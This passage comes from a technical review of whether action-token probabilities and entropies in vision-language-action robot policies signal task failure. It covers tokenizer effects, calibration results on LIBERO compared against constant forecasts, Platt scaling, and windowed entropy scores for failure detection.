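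*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) instead samples a batch of action chunks, sorts the sampled positions at each time step into three-dimensional bins, and computes the entropy of the counts. If those bins were 5 mm wide, samples from the four neighbouring bins in the example would usually all land in one 5 mm bin and give an entropy of zero, while the left-right split would still give 0.69. The paper uses positions in space because uncertainty about joint velocities does not necessarily matter for the task. That concern also applies to token entropy when the tokens encode joint angles, as in *TOAST*'s real-robot experiments. Sampling requires several predictions for each decision, while token entropy requires only one.

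Where the tokens have no usable order, as in UniVLA, a monitor has to decode them before it can measure distance. Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ActionPiece*, define a distance between two decoded commands that adds up differences in position $p$, orientation $R$ and gripper state $g$:

$$\delta=\alpha_p\left\|\frac{p-p'}{s_p}\right\|^2+\alpha_R\left(\frac{d(R,R')}{s_R}\right)^2+\alpha_g\,|g-g'|^2$$

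Here $d(R,R')$ is the smallest rotation that turns one orientation into the other, $s_p$ and $s_R$ are scales fitted to the training data, and the $\alpha$ values are fixed weights. Lian and colleagues use this distance to train and evaluate tokenizers, but the average distance between sampled actions would also work as an uncertainty score for any tokenizer. Choosing the weights would still require judging how many millimetres of error are as serious as a wrong gripper state.

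Training can also teach a model which bins are close together. Yi and colleagues train some of their policies with a smoothed loss that gives part of the target probability to nearby bins. This raises the entropy even of a policy that matches its targets perfectly. If the target were 0.6 for the demonstrated bin and 0.2 for each neighbour, a perfect prediction would have an entropy of 0.95 nats, more than the left-right split in the table.

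### Chunks of varying length

FAST uses more tokens for abrupt movements than for smooth ones, because abrupt movements leave more nonzero coefficients after rounding. Karli and colleagues note that $\pi_0$-FAST's tokens therefore do not correspond one-to-one with the actions in a chunk. This makes both averages and sums over the tokens hard to interpret.

An average hides a bad token in a long chunk. If one token has a probability of 0.05 and all the others 0.99, the average negative logarithm is 0.31 for a chunk of 10 tokens but only 0.06 for a chunk of 60, about the same as for 10 tokens that all have a probability of 0.94. Summing the negative logarithms has the same weakness as the joint probability. A chunk of 60 tokens at 0.95 each adds up to 3.08 nats, about as much as the chunk of 10 with the bad token. Karli and colleagues avoid both problems by passing the whole sequence, padded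 to a fixed length, to a small trained network.

Some token sequences do not decode into an action. *ActionCodec2* (2026) explains that FAST's tokens must expand to exactly as many numbers as the chunk requires; otherwise, decoding aborts and the robot holds still for the whole chunk. *TOAST* instead discards the sequence and runs the model again on the next image, and reports that this is rarely necessary. In either case, the token probabilities describe a movement the robot never makes. Simple binning avoids the problem because every sequence of the right length is a valid action.

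### Several token sequences for one movement

Merged tokens also allow the same movement to have several spellings. If the rounded coefficients are 3, 0, 0, −1 and the vocabulary contains the pairs (3, 0), (0, 0) and (0, −1) as well as the single numbers, the policy can write the chunk as (3, 0)(0, −1), as (3)(0, 0)(−1), or in several other ways. All of them produce exactly the same motion. The probability of the motion $a$ is the sum over every sequence $t$ that decodes to it:

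$$p(a\mid o)=\sum_{t:\,\mathrm{decode}(t)=a}p(t\mid o)$$

If a policy assigns probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 to three token sequences that decode to the same motion, the total probability of that motion is 1. A monitor that uses only the probability of the chosen sequence would still report a confidence of 0.40, and the entropy over the three sequences is 1.08 nats.

How much the probability of one spelling understates that of the motion depends on training. FAST always uses the same spelling for a given action chunk, so the policy learns to favour it. *TOAST* measured this preference on 100 held-out LIBERO demonstrations by comparing the loss on the standard spelling with the average loss on 63 alternatives. Policies trained on one fixed spelling had a consistently much lower loss on the standard spelling, so its probability is probably only a little below that of the motion.

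*TOAST* picks a spelling at random from up to 64 candidates at each training step, which reduced the gap to nearly zero. Success on LIBERO barely changed with all the training data (91.4%, against 90.9% with a fixed spelling), but it rose from 36.0% to 42.8% with one sixteenth of the data. On four real-robot tasks it rose by 15.8 percentage points. The same training makes token probabilities harder to use as a warning signal, because the policy learns to spread its probability over spellings. With 64 candidates, this can add as much as $\ln 64=4.16$ nats of entropy per chunk that are unrelated to the movement. *TOAST* did not test failure detection, so the size of the effect on an alarm is unknown. A monitor could add up the probabilities of the candidate spellings, but it would have to run the model on each one.

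### Why entropies from different tokenizers are not comparable

Narrower bins raise the entropy even when the movement is no less certain. Yi and colleagues use 512 bins per dimension by default, twice as many as OpenVLA. A distribution spread evenly over four of OpenVLA's bins would cover eight of theirs, so its entropy would rise from 1.39 to 2.08 nats. Each halving of the bin width adds about 0.69 nats to the entropy of a smooth distribution.

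The position of the boundaries matters as well. If demonstrators' movements vary by a tenth of a millimetre around the centre of a bin, they all get the same token. If they vary by the same amount around a boundary, they split between two tokens, and even a perfect policy has an entropy of 0.69. Chen and colleagues express this as a floor under the training loss. For a token sequence $C$ and an observation $O$,

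$$\mathcal{L}=H(C\mid O)+\mathbb{E}_O\bigl[\mathrm{KL}\bigl(P(\cdot\mid O)\,\|\,p_\psi(\cdot\mid O)\bigr)\bigr]\;\ge\;H(C\mid O)$$

where $P$ is the distribution of tokens in the demonstrations and $p_\psi$ is the policy's. More training can shrink the second term, but the first depends on the tokenizer.

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reconstruction Error*, compared two tokenizers under otherwise equal conditions. Both turned chunks of 16 actions from LIBERO-Spatial into 14 tokens with 256 possible values each. One kept the two lowest cosine frequencies of each dimension, as in FAST but without the merging step. The other used principal component analysis, which finds the combinations of dimensions and time steps that vary most in the training data. The cosine tokens had an entropy of 5.92 bits and the principal component tokens 6.67 bits, a difference of 0.75 bits (0.52 nats).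 The cosine tokens also reproduced the actions less precisely, with a mean squared error of 0.0091 compared with 0.0083.

These entropies describe the tokenized demonstrations, not the predictions of a policy. When Yang and colleagues trained the same model on each set of tokens, the losses differed in the same direction but by less (3.42 nats per token for the cosine version and 3.51 for the other). These losses come from one task and one training run. A loss of 3.42 means the policy gave the demonstrated token a typical probability of only about 3%, yet it completed 45 of 50 attempts at that task, and the policy with the higher loss completed 48. Across all nine tasks seen in training and three training runs, the cosine version succeeded slightly more often (86.2% against 83.2%), but it succeeded less often in one of the runs.

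Dividing each entropy by its maximum, a common way to compare vocabularies of different sizes, would not remove this gap, because both tokenizers use 256 values and 14 tokens and so have the same maximum. An alarm threshold chosen for one tokenizer would therefore need to be validated again for the other, even with the same model, robot and demonstrations.

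## Are action-token probabilities calibrated to task success?

Zollo and Zemel ran the largest test of whether token probabilities match success rates. They tested the four models compared above on all four LIBERO suites. They also tested two quantized versions of OpenVLA, which store each weight in 8 or 4 bits to save memory, on every suite except LIBERO-10. Each of the 22 combinations of model and suite had 500 rollouts.

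The confidence is again the arithmetic mean of the selected-token probabilities in the first action, so it is a forecast from one image and one instruction. The first action was chosen because a warning is most useful before the robot has touched anything, and because an average over the whole rollout would often include values from after the failure.

The table lists the study's results, sorted by success rate within each model. The last column is not from the study. It is calculated from the success rates and gives the Brier score of a forecaster who predicts the suite's success rate as the probability of success for every rollout.

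| Model | Suite | Success rate | ECE | Brier score | Brier score of the constant forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | Object | 0.880 | 0.060 | 0.108 | 0.106 |
| | Spatial | 0.828 | 0.088 | 0.150 | 0.142 |
| | Goal | 0.758 | 0.151 | 0.207 | 0.183 |
| | LIBERO-10 | 0.532 | 0.381 | 0.398 | 0.249 |
| OpenVLA, 8-bit | Object | 0.876 | 0.057 | 0.110 | 0.109 |
| | Spatial | 0.844 | 0.070 | 0.138 | 0.132 |
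| | Goal | 0.760 | 0.140 | 0.205 | 0.182 |
| OpenVLA, 4-bit | Object | 0.850 | 0.091 | 0.135 | 0.128 |
| | Spatial | 0.822 | 0.067 | 0.149 | 0.146 |
| | Goal | 0.712 | 0.161 | 0.231 | 0.205 |
| MolmoAct | Object | 0.936 | 0.046 | 0.062 | 0.060 |
| | Spatial | 0.860 | 0.113 | 0.134 | 0.120 |
| | Goal | 0.846 | 0.129 | 0.146 | 0.130 |
| | LIBERO-10 | 0.772 | 0.175 | 0.205 | 0.176 |
| UniVLA | Spatial | 0.972 | 0.162 | 0.064 | 0.027 |
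| | Object | 0.962 | 0.082 | 0.054 | 0.037 |
| | Goal | 0.958 | 0.116 | 0.066 | 0.040 |
| | LIBERO-10 | 0.932 | 0.134 | 0.092 | 0.063 |
| NORA | Object | 0.960 | 0.210 | 0.090 | 0.038 |
| | Spatial | 0.894 | 0.099 | 0.105 | 0.095 |
| | Goal | 0.880 | 0.065 | 0.111 | 0.106 |
| | LIBERO-10 | 0.674 | 0.184 | 0.260 | 0.220 |

OpenVLA alone covers almost the whole range of observed ECE values, from 0.060 on Object to 0.381 on LIBERO-10, where it succeeds only 53.2% of the time. The value on Object is close to the lowest this test could measure, since sampling noise alone would produce an ECE of about 0.04 there. Quantizing the weights to 8 bits hardly changes OpenVLA's results. Quantizing them to 4 bits raises ECE on Object and Goal but lowers it on Spatial.

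### Does a better policy have better-calibrated confidence?

An influential early study of image classifiers found modern neural networks poorly calibrated, which suggested that calibration worsens as accuracy improves. Later work found that more accurate networks are generally better calibrated. If the later finding also held for robot models, developers could concentrate on success rates and correct the models' confidence afterwards.

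The first version of Zollo and Zemel's study, from July 2025, concluded that better task performance goes with better calibration. The current version finds that the relation depends on the architecture. For OpenVLA and MolmoAct, ECE rises at every step as the success rate falls. UniVLA and NORA show no such trend, and both have their highest ECE on the suite where they succeed most often.

The confidence is too low on those suites. NORA's success rate on Object is 96%, and confidence cannot exceed 1, so overconfidence can account for at most 0.04 of its ECE of 0.210. At least 0.17 must come from underconfidence.

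Zollo and Zemel suggest that the training objective may explain the difference. In OpenVLA and MolmoAct, the cross-entropy loss directly trains the probabilities of bins that represent movements. UniVLA and NORA use learned or compressed codes and additional training objectives, which could weaken the link between token probability and success. They leave testing this explanation to future work.

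A simpler explanation fits OpenVLA's numbers. Its mean confidence appears to stay almost the same from Object to LIBERO-10, while its success rate falls by 35 percentage points. ECE can't be smaller than the gap between mean confidence and success rate, so mean confidence was at most 0.94 on Object, 0.92 on Spatial, and 0.91 on both Goal and LIBERO-10. The Brier scores would imply almost the same values (0.93, 0.91, 0.91 and 0.92, respectively) if OpenVLA gave every rollout in a suite the same overly high confidence.

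A policy that always reported a confidence of 0.92 would show the same trend. It would look well calibrated on a suite where it succeeds about nine times in ten and badly calibrated on a hard one, even though it could not tell the two apart. MolmoAct's figures can be read the same way, with a mean confidence of at most 0.95 to 0.98 on each suite.

Brier score and NLL rise roughly steadily with the failure rate for all four models. Much of that rise would occur with any forecast, because outcomes become harder to predict as the success rate falls toward 50%. The last column of the table rises for the same reason.

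### A constant forecast scores better in all 22 cases

Always forecasting the suite's success rate $p$ gives a Brier score of $p(1-p)$. Token confidence has a higher (worse) score than this constant forecast in every row of the table. For OpenVLA, token confidence scores 0.150 against the constant forecast's 0.142 on Spatial, and 0.398 against 0.249 on LIBERO-10. The gap is smallest for the 8-bit OpenVLA on Object, at 0.110 against 0.109. The constant forecast also has a better NLL in all 22 rows.

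Nobody knows $p$ until the rollouts are over, but an operator could estimate it from earlier ones. With $n$ of them, the expected Brier score rises only to

$$p(1-p)\left(1+\frac{1}{n}\right)$$

With 100 earlier rollouts the increase is 1%, and the constant forecast would still do better in 21 of the 22 rows. Raw token probabilities need no earlier rollouts, which is an advantage on a new task. But on LIBERO-10, always forecasting 50% also needs no data, and it scores better than OpenVLA's confidence, with a Brier score of 0.25 compared with 0.398 and an NLL of 0.69 compared with 1.38.

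Losing to a constant forecast does not prove that a score has no information, since the invented detector that separated failures from successes perfectly also had a worse Brier score than a constant. To tell the two cases apart, it helps to split the Brier score into two terms, as *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks* does. Let $\eta$ be the true success rate among all rollouts that have the same confidence $c$. Then

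$$\mathrm{BS}=\mathbb{E}\bigl[(c-\eta)^2\bigr]+\mathbb{E}\bigl[\eta(1-\eta)\bigr]$$

The first term is the calibration error. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if every confidence were corrected to the true rate. Since the average of $\eta$ is $p$, the second term equals $p(1-p)-\mathrm{Var}(\eta)$, which gives

$$\mathrm{BS}-p(1-p)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[(c-\eta)^2\bigr]-\mathrm{Var}(\eta)$$

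The variance of $\eta$ measures how much the success rate differs between high-confidence and low-confidence rollouts. In all 22 rows, the calibration error is larger than this variance.

Zollo and Zemel's figures give a rough estimate of $\mathrm{Var}(\eta)$. They report a version of ECE that is the square root of the average squared gap, so its square approximates the calibration term. For OpenVLA on Spatial, this version is 0.106, so the calibration term is about 0.0113. The Brier score exceeds the constant forecast's by 0.0074, and subtracting this excess from the calibration term leaves about 0.004 for $\mathrm{Var}(\eta)$, or 2.7% of $p(1-p)$.

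The same estimate is roughly 4% or less for every combination in the table. Even if the confidence were unrelated to the outcome, chance differences among 12 groups would produce about 2%. So even a perfect correction of the first-step confidence would probably do little better than a constant forecast. The estimate doesn't capture differences within a group, and it applies only to the first step. Zollo and Zemel found that OpenVLA's calibration improves as a rollout approaches its halfway point.

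They also ran their own comparison with a constant. For each combination they replaced every confidence with the mean confidence $\bar c$ of its 500 rollouts. The resulting Brier score is

$$p(1-p)+(\bar c-p)^2$$

This control keeps the policy's overall confidence, accurate or not, and removes only the differences between rollouts. They conclude that the gap between mean confidence and success rate explains part, but not all, of the relation between performance and calibration. The Brier scores of the original and the constant confidence generally differed little, but the NLL differed more in several settings, which they attribute to individual failures with very high confidence.

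Differences in confidence between rollouts can worsen the Brier score, as they did slightly for OpenVLA on LIBERO-10. Its mean confidence was at most 0.913, so a control that gives every rollout this mean has a Brier score of at most 0.394, compared with 0.398 for the original confidence.

Zollo and Zemel nevertheless conclude that VLAs "can already provide informative confidence signals". Low ECE is weak support for this claim, because a constant confidence score can have low ECE too. Their results from later in the rollout are better evidence than those from the first step.

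### Platt scaling

When the confidence is at the wrong level, the usual remedy is to fit a correction on rollouts with known outcomes. Platt scaling passes the confidence through a curve with two adjustable numbers:

$$g(c)=\sigma(\alpha c+\beta),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

The slope $\alpha$ sets how much the corrected value changes with the original one, and $\beta$ shifts the whole curve up or down. Developers choose both to minimize the NLL on the labelled rollouts. The correction does not change the robot's actions.

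Suppose that rollouts succeed 80% of the time when their raw confidence is 0.92 and 50% when it is 0.84. A curve with $\alpha=17.3$ and $\beta=-14.53$ turns these confidences into 0.80 and 0.50, and a raw value of 0.88 into 0.67. If success does not depend on the raw confidence, the best slope is zero, and the curve gives every rollout the average success rate. The corrected confidence then has almost no calibration error but is useless for choosing which rollout to stop.

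Platt scaling with a positive slope preserves the ranking of rollouts and therefore the AUROC. In the example, an alarm at a corrected confidence of 0.50 stops the same rollouts as an alarm at a raw confidence of 0.84. A negative slope would reverse the ranking, which would suggest that rollouts with higher raw confidence succeed less often.

A robot can use a calibrated probability of success to decide when to ask for help. If a failure is five times as bad as a request for help, the robot should ask whenever its chance of success is below 80%. This rule requires the probability to be calibrated and the relation between confidence and success to be the same as in the labelled rollouts. A new task or a different camera position can change that relation.

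Changing the ranking requires new information or a different policy. *CalVLA* (2026) retrains the policy on outcomes to make its token confidence higher in successful attempts than in failed attempts at the same task, compared at a similar fraction of the way through. Retraining can also change how the robot moves, so *CalVLA* evaluates the success rate as well as the ranking of failures.

### One correction per action dimension

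A single curve treats the average over all seven dimensions as one number. Zollo and Zemel expected the dimensions to need different corrections, because demonstrations contain gripper commands almost everywhere but only rarely a wrist rotation of 90 degrees. The twofold differences in ECE between dimensions supported this, and they proposed fitting one curve for each dimension $d$ and then averaging:

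$$\tilde c=\frac1D\sum_{d=1}^{D}\sigma(\alpha_d\,p_d+\beta_d)$$

Here $p_d$ is the probability of the selected token in dimension $d$. For OpenVLA, this means fitting 14 numbers instead of two.

They tested the method on MolmoAct and all three versions of OpenVLA, on the Spatial and Goal suites. In each of 1,000 random splits, they fitted the curves on 100 rollouts and measured ECE on the other 400. They compared it with ordinary Platt scaling and three other corrections. Temperature scaling divides the logits by a fitted number, histogram binning replaces each confidence with the success rate of its group, and Platt binning combines a fitted curve with grouping. The per-dimension version consistently had a lower ECE than the alternatives, by almost 20% in some cases.

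This improvement may be smaller on new rollouts. A hundred OpenVLA rollouts on Spatial contain only about 17 failures, and the correction has 14 parameters to fit. The 1,000 splits also reuse the same 500 rollouts, so the small error bars do not show how much the result would vary with new ones. With 40 test rollouts per group, even a perfectly calibrated policy would show an ECE of about 0.05 on Spatial, which makes it hard to tell good corrections apart.

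Averaging seven calibrated values does not generally give a calibrated result. Suppose half of all rollouts succeed, and two dimensions provide independent evidence that each, alone, implies an 80% chance of success. Together they imply a 94% chance, because multiplying their odds of 4 to 1 gives 16 to 1, but their average is still 80%.

Separate curves can change the ranking of rollouts, which a single curve cannot. Suppose two rollouts each have one translation token and one gripper token, with probabilities of 0.60 and 0.99 in the first rollout and 0.66 and 0.90 in the second. The plain average ranks the first higher (0.795 against 0.780). If the gripper's curve is flat at 0.80 and the translation's is $\sigma(10p-6)$, the corrected averages are 0.65 and 0.72, and the second ranks higher. The separate curves are a limited form of learned weighting. Zollo and Zemel evaluated this correction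 by its ECE, so it is an open question whether it also separates failures from successes better.

Like any weighting by dimension, the method doesn't apply to UniVLA or NORA.

### Recalibration on another model

Huang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *VLAConf*, tested raw and corrected token confidence on OpenVLA-OFT, a faster variant of OpenVLA that they ran with discrete action tokens. The correction averages confidence over paraphrases of the instruction, as Zollo and Zemel also propose, and then applies Platt scaling. The table lists ECE and then the Brier score for confidence before the first action. The last column is again calculated from the success rates.

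| Suite | Success rate | Raw token confidence | Paraphrases and Platt scaling | Brier score of the constant forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 0.760 | 0.211 / 0.232 | 0.018 / 0.182 | 0.182 |
| Object | 0.688 | 0.134 / 0.240 | 0.023 / 0.214 | 0.215 |
| Goal | 0.882 | 0.291 / 0.194 | 0.067 / 0.115 | 0.104 |

The raw confidence is again worse than the constant forecast on every suite. On the Goal suite it is mostly too low, since overconfidence can account for at most 0.118 of the ECE of 0.291. The original OpenVLA seems overconfident instead, so an operator can't assume that a correction fitted for one version of a model will suit another.

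The corrected confidence has a much lower ECE, but its Brier score only about matches that of the constant forecast on Spatial and Object, and is worse on Goal. Huang and colleagues explain that the paraphrase scores lie close together, and Platt scaling moves them near the average success rate, which barely separates successes from failures. They were comparing this baseline with their own method, so they had an incentive to find weaknesses in it, but the near-equality with $p(1-p)$ follows directly from the numbers.

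### Shifted scenes

Huang and colleagues also used LIBERO-Pro and LIBERO-Plus, two extensions of the benchmark that change, for example, the objects, camera, lighting or task. OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in only 2.2% of rollouts when the task changed and 3.4% when the camera changed.

Yet for all eleven kinds of change, the corrected token confidence had a first-step ECE of less than 0.04 and a Brier score within 0.002 of the constant forecast's. The calibration looks robust because Huang and colleagues fitted a new Platt curve with labelled rollouts from each shifted suite. After a change that makes the robot fail almost every time, such a curve can map every token confidence to a value near zero.

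A robot in use would have to keep its old calibration curve until someone collected new labels. If its raw confidence did not drop sharply after the camera moved, a curve fitted on the standard suites would still give a confidence of roughly 0.7 to 0.9, while the robot succeeded in about one attempt in thirty. Their experiment does not test a curve reused this way.

*Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) compares tasks instead of rollouts to test whether a policy's average uncertainty is higher on tasks where it succeeds less often. It reports rank correlations, where 1 means that uncertainty orders the tasks perfectly. Two scores based on the vision-language model's entropy and perplexity had correlations of −0.09 and −0.14, with standard deviations of 0.19 and 0.25 over three training runs. Neither is distinguishable from zero, whereas the best measure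 of disagreement between two policies reached 0.75.

### Real robots

The evidence from physical robots is limited and mostly concerns scores other than action-token probabilities. *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks* uses two sets of recordings published with the *SAFE* detector. In the first, OpenVLA controlled a WidowX arm in 532 rollouts and succeeded in 45.8% of them. In the second, $\pi_0$-FAST controlled a Franka arm in 780 rollouts, half of them successful by design. A constant forecast would score about 0.25 on both.

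None of the five raw token scores in the comparison beat the constant. Their Brier scores ranged from 0.255 to 0.579 on the WidowX arm and from 0.281 to 0.361 on the Franka arm. However, the token scores are negative log-probabilities and entropies, which the evaluation treats as probabilities of failure. A negative log-probability exceeds 1 when the token's probability is below 0.37, so part of the error comes from the units. A small network trained on the token probabilities and rollout outcomes beat the constant, scoring 0.192 on new WidowX tasks and 0.228 on new Franka tasks.

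Huang and colleagues ran 151 rollouts on a Franka arm, but they tested their own score, which uses the policy's internal features instead of its token probabilities. After Platt scaling, the Brier scores were 0.053 for placing a cup, 0.155 for putting a toy duck into a cooker and 0.271 for folding a towel. A constant forecast for each task would do better, scoring 0.038, 0.153 and 0.250. With about 50 rollouts per task, these differences are too small to show that the score is uninformative, but they give no sign that it improves on a constant forecast.

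Neither study measures whether the mean token probability before the first action matches the success rate of a physical robot. Zollo and Zemel estimate that repeating their study on hardware would take thousands of rollouts.

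## When in an episode the signal appears, and how to pool it over time

Later steps add information that the first image lacks, so Zollo and Zemel also measured confidence at 100 points in each rollout, from 0% to 99% of its length. They did this for OpenVLA and its 8-bit version on the Spatial, Object and Goal suites, then repeated the analysis with UniVLA.

### Calibration over the course of a rollout

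When confidence was taken from the current step alone, ECE and Brier score fell sharply until about halfway through the rollout in all six OpenVLA settings, then stayed level or rose back towards their starting values. The gap in average confidence between successful and failed rollouts tended to be widest at about the same point and closed again near the end. UniVLA's calibration also improved at first and then got worse. Zollo and Zemel attribute the worsening calibration late in the rollout to policies that still assign high confidence to their next movement after success is no longer possible.

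They also tested two ways of pooling the steps. Averaging the latest five steps lowered the Brier score around the middle of the rollout but did not always lower ECE. Averaging all steps so far improved the Brier score throughout but generally worsened ECE. At 99% of the rollout, nearly all attempts in the group with the lowest average confidence had failed, but their average confidence was still high. The average therefore ranked these failures correctly but was too high, which recalibration can fix. However, a ranking at 99% of the rollout comes too late for an alarm.

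### Percent completion depends on the outcome

Completion is the current step divided by the total number of steps in the rollout, so it is known only after the rollout ends. Zollo and Zemel point this out and describe their analysis as an offline diagnostic.

The gap in confidence at the halfway point also compares robots that have been running for different lengths of time, because LIBERO stops a rollout as soon as the robot succeeds, while a failed rollout continues to a fixed step limit. A copy on Hugging Face of an evaluation script for the $\pi_0$ models sets this limit at 220 steps for Spatial. With that limit, every failure reaches its halfway point at step 110, but a success that takes 120 steps reaches it at step 60.

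Many of the failures may also have started by the halfway point. According to *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026), 64 to 66% of the frames in OpenVLA's failed simulated attempts come after the failure begins. If Zollo and Zemel's rollouts followed a similar pattern, a typical failed attempt went wrong about a third of the way through. Low confidence at the halfway point would then detect a failure in progress rather than predict one, which is still useful if the robot can recover.

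*Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks* uses the same relative time $q$ for a sequential Brier score. With $T_i$ for the length of rollout $i$ and $f_i(t)$ for the predicted chance of success after $t$ steps, the score is

$$\mathrm{BS}(q)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl(f_i(qT_i)-y_i\bigr)^2$$

A predictor could score better on this measure just by counting steps. With a limit of 520 steps, every failed rollout is at step 390 when $q=0.75$, and every successful rollout that finished before the limit is at an earlier step. This problem does not arise in that paper's two sets of real-robot recordings, because all rollouts of a task have the same length.

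### How an average hides a short spike

Averaging entropy over all steps can also hide the signal, because a failed rollout may have low entropy at most steps and high entropy only briefly, when the failure begins. Tang, Wang and colleagues call this the "Averaging Trap" in *Shifting Uncertainty to Critical Moments*.

For example, in a hypothetical failed rollout of 300 steps, entropy is 0.5 nats except for 20 steps at 1.5 nats. Those 20 steps raise the rollout's mean entropy by only 0.07 nats, to 0.57, but the 60-step window that contains them has a mean of 0.83. The table compares this rollout with a hypothetical successful rollout of 120 steps, which has three steps at 3 nats and the rest at 0.5.

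| Rollout | Mean of all steps | Highest single step | Highest 60-step mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure, 20 steps at 1.5 nats | 0.567 | 1.5 | 0.833 |
| Success, 3 steps at 3 nats | 0.563 | 3.0 | 0.625 |

The mean is nearly the same for both rollouts, but the single-step maximum is higher for the success. Only the windowed score is clearly higher for the failure, because the window preserves a spike that lasts a second and dilutes one that lasts a few steps.

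Tang and colleagues' results match the example. In their experiments, the plain mean consistently did better than the highest single value, the mean of the top 5% and a smoothed maximum. Successful rollouts also contain brief spikes while the robot handles an object. *AdaNav* (2025), a study of robots that navigate by following instructions, likewise reports that high entropy over a long stretch went with failure, while short spikes also occurred in many successful trajectories. A spike lasting a few steps is therefore weak evidence of failure, and the useful signal seems to last for seconds.

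### Windows, direction changes and dimension weights

Tang and colleagues compute their score in three steps. First, they average the token entropies $H_{t,d}$ of the seven dimensions at each time step $t$ and take the highest mean over any window of $w$ consecutive steps:

$$e_t=\frac17\sum_{d=1}^{7}H_{t,d},\qquad S_{\text{window}}=\max_t\;\frac1w\sum_{k=t}^{t+w-1}e_k$$

Second, they change the weight of an entropy value when the commanded direction flips, since a robot that keeps reversing may be shaking or hesitating. With $a_{t,d}$ for the command in dimension $d$,

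$$\tilde H_{t,d}=\begin{cases}\alpha\,H_{t,d} & \text{if } a_{t,d}\text{ and }a_{t-1,d}\text{ have opposite signs}\\(1-\alpha)\,H_{t,d} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

With $\alpha=0.9$, an entropy of 1 nat counts as 0.9 if the direction has just flipped and as 0.1 if it has not. The rule uses the policy's commands, so sensor noise cannot trigger it. It ignores the size of the movement, so a change from +0.1 mm to −0.1 mm counts as much as the reversal of a fast movement. Such small corrections may be normal when the gripper lines up with an object.

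Third, they give each dimension its own weight $\beta_d$:

$$S=\max_t\;\frac1w\sum_{k=t}^{t+w-1}\sum_{d=1}^{7}\beta_d\,\tilde H_{k,d}$$

They choose $w$, $\alpha$ and the seven weights together by Bayesian optimization, which builds a statistical model of how the AUROC depends on the settings, uses it to pick the next settings to try, and updates it with the result. This typically needs fewer than 50 trials, which take under five minutes on one consumer graphics card.

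### Results on LIBERO

Tang and colleagues ran OpenVLA for 500 rollouts on each suite, tuned the settings and alarm threshold on half of the rollouts, and tested on the other half. Each cell below gives the test AUROC and then the accuracy, the share of rollouts the alarm classified correctly. The last column is calculated from the suites' success rates.

| Suite | Mean of all steps | Window ($w=70$) | Flip weight ($\alpha=0.9$) | Window and flip weight ($w=60$, $\alpha=0.9$) | All three steps, tuned | Always predict success |
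|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 0.845 / 0.892 | 0.908 / 0.912 | 0.847 / 0.868 | 0.919 / 0.948 | 0.936 / 0.939 | 0.500 / 0.796 |
| Object | 0.542 / 0.744 | 0.765 / 0.744 | 0.567 / 0.768 | 0.772 / 0.768 | 0.793 / 0.692 | 0.500 / 0.680 |
| Goal | 0.641 / 0.755 | 0.837 / 0.846 | 0.670 / 0.819 | 0.841 / 0.843 | 0.811 / 0.807 | 0.500 / 0.762 |
| LIBERO-10 | 0.468 / 0.622 | 0.699 / 0.691 | 0.508 / 0.606 | 0.738 / 0.711 | 0.838 / 0.743 | 0.500 / 0.542 |

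The plain mean is worse than guessing on LIBERO-10 but has an AUROC of 0.845 on Spatial. Zollo and Zemel may have found averaging promising because they did not include LIBERO-10 in their analysis over time.

Most of the improvement comes from the window, which alone raises AUROC by 0.06 on Spatial and by about 0.2 on the other three suites. The flip weight adds at most 0.04, with or without the window.

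Tuning helps most on LIBERO-10, where it raises AUROC from 0.738 to 0.838, and slightly on Spatial and Object. On Goal, the tuned score does worse than the fixed settings on both measures. The Goal test half has about 60 failures, so the standard error of an AUROC near 0.82 is about 0.035. The loss of 0.03 on Goal could therefore be chance, as could the small gains on Spatial and Object.

On Object, the tuned score has the highest AUROC, but its accuracy is only 0.692, compared with 0.744 for the plain mean and 0.680 for a detector that never raises an alarm. Part of the reason may be that Tang and colleagues chose the threshold that maximized the share of failures caught minus the share of successes flagged. This weights the two shares equally, but successes are twice as common on Object, so flagging a given share of successes lowers accuracy about twice as much as missing the same share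 of failures. The threshold may also have fitted the tuning half better than the test half.

### What the tuned settings suggest

| Suite | Window (steps) | Flip weight $\alpha$ | Dimensions with a weight above 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 93 | 0.95 | Vertical movement, gripper |
| Object | 62 | 0.05 | Pitch, yaw, gripper |
| Goal | 72 | 0.05 | Pitch, gripper |
| LIBERO-10 | 100 | 0.95 | Sideways and vertical movement, gripper |

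With the flip weight at $\alpha=0.95$, entropy during a change of direction counts 19 times as much as entropy during steady movement, and at $\alpha=0.05$ it counts one nineteenth as much. Tang and colleagues describe oscillation as "a strong indicator of failure" based on a sweep of $\alpha$ on LIBERO-10, but their own optimization produced the opposite weighting on the Object and Goal suites.

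All four flip weights are also at the edge of their search range, as are the gripper weight on every suite and the window on LIBERO-10, so the best values may lie outside the ranges searched.

To check for overfitting, Tang and colleagues applied the settings tuned on Spatial to the other suites. The AUROC was 0.780 on Object and 0.819 on Goal, close to the results with each suite's own settings. The flip weight tuned on Spatial was at the opposite extreme from the one tuned on each of these two suites, so the flip weight probably matters little for them.

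The transfer to LIBERO-10 is more puzzling. The Spatial settings score only 0.715 there, while LIBERO-10's own settings, which are almost the same, score 0.838. Both have a flip weight of 0.95 and the maximum weight on vertical movement and the gripper, and their windows differ by seven steps. The largest difference is the weight on sideways movement, which is 2.6 for Spatial and 6.9 for LIBERO-10. Either uncertainty about sideways movement is unusually informative on LIBERO-10, or the tuned result is unstable. Repeating the tuning on other random halves of the rollouts would help distinguish these explanations.

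### Failed rollouts are longer

A more serious problem is that a rollout's length alone reveals the outcome. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency*, ran OpenVLA-OFT on a version of Spatial with an added mug as a distraction. In 500 rollouts with 51 failures, the number of times the policy planned a new chunk of actions separated failures from successes with an AUROC of 0.999. This is because the failures are the rollouts that reach the step limit, so the count gives no warning before a failure.

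The evaluation software sets the step limit. The documentation of LeRobot, an open-source robotics library, lists 280 steps for Spatial, whereas the $\pi_0$ script uses 220. The longest human demonstration in that suite has 193 steps. The same policy's failures would be 27% longer under LeRobot's limit, which could change any score that depends on episode length.

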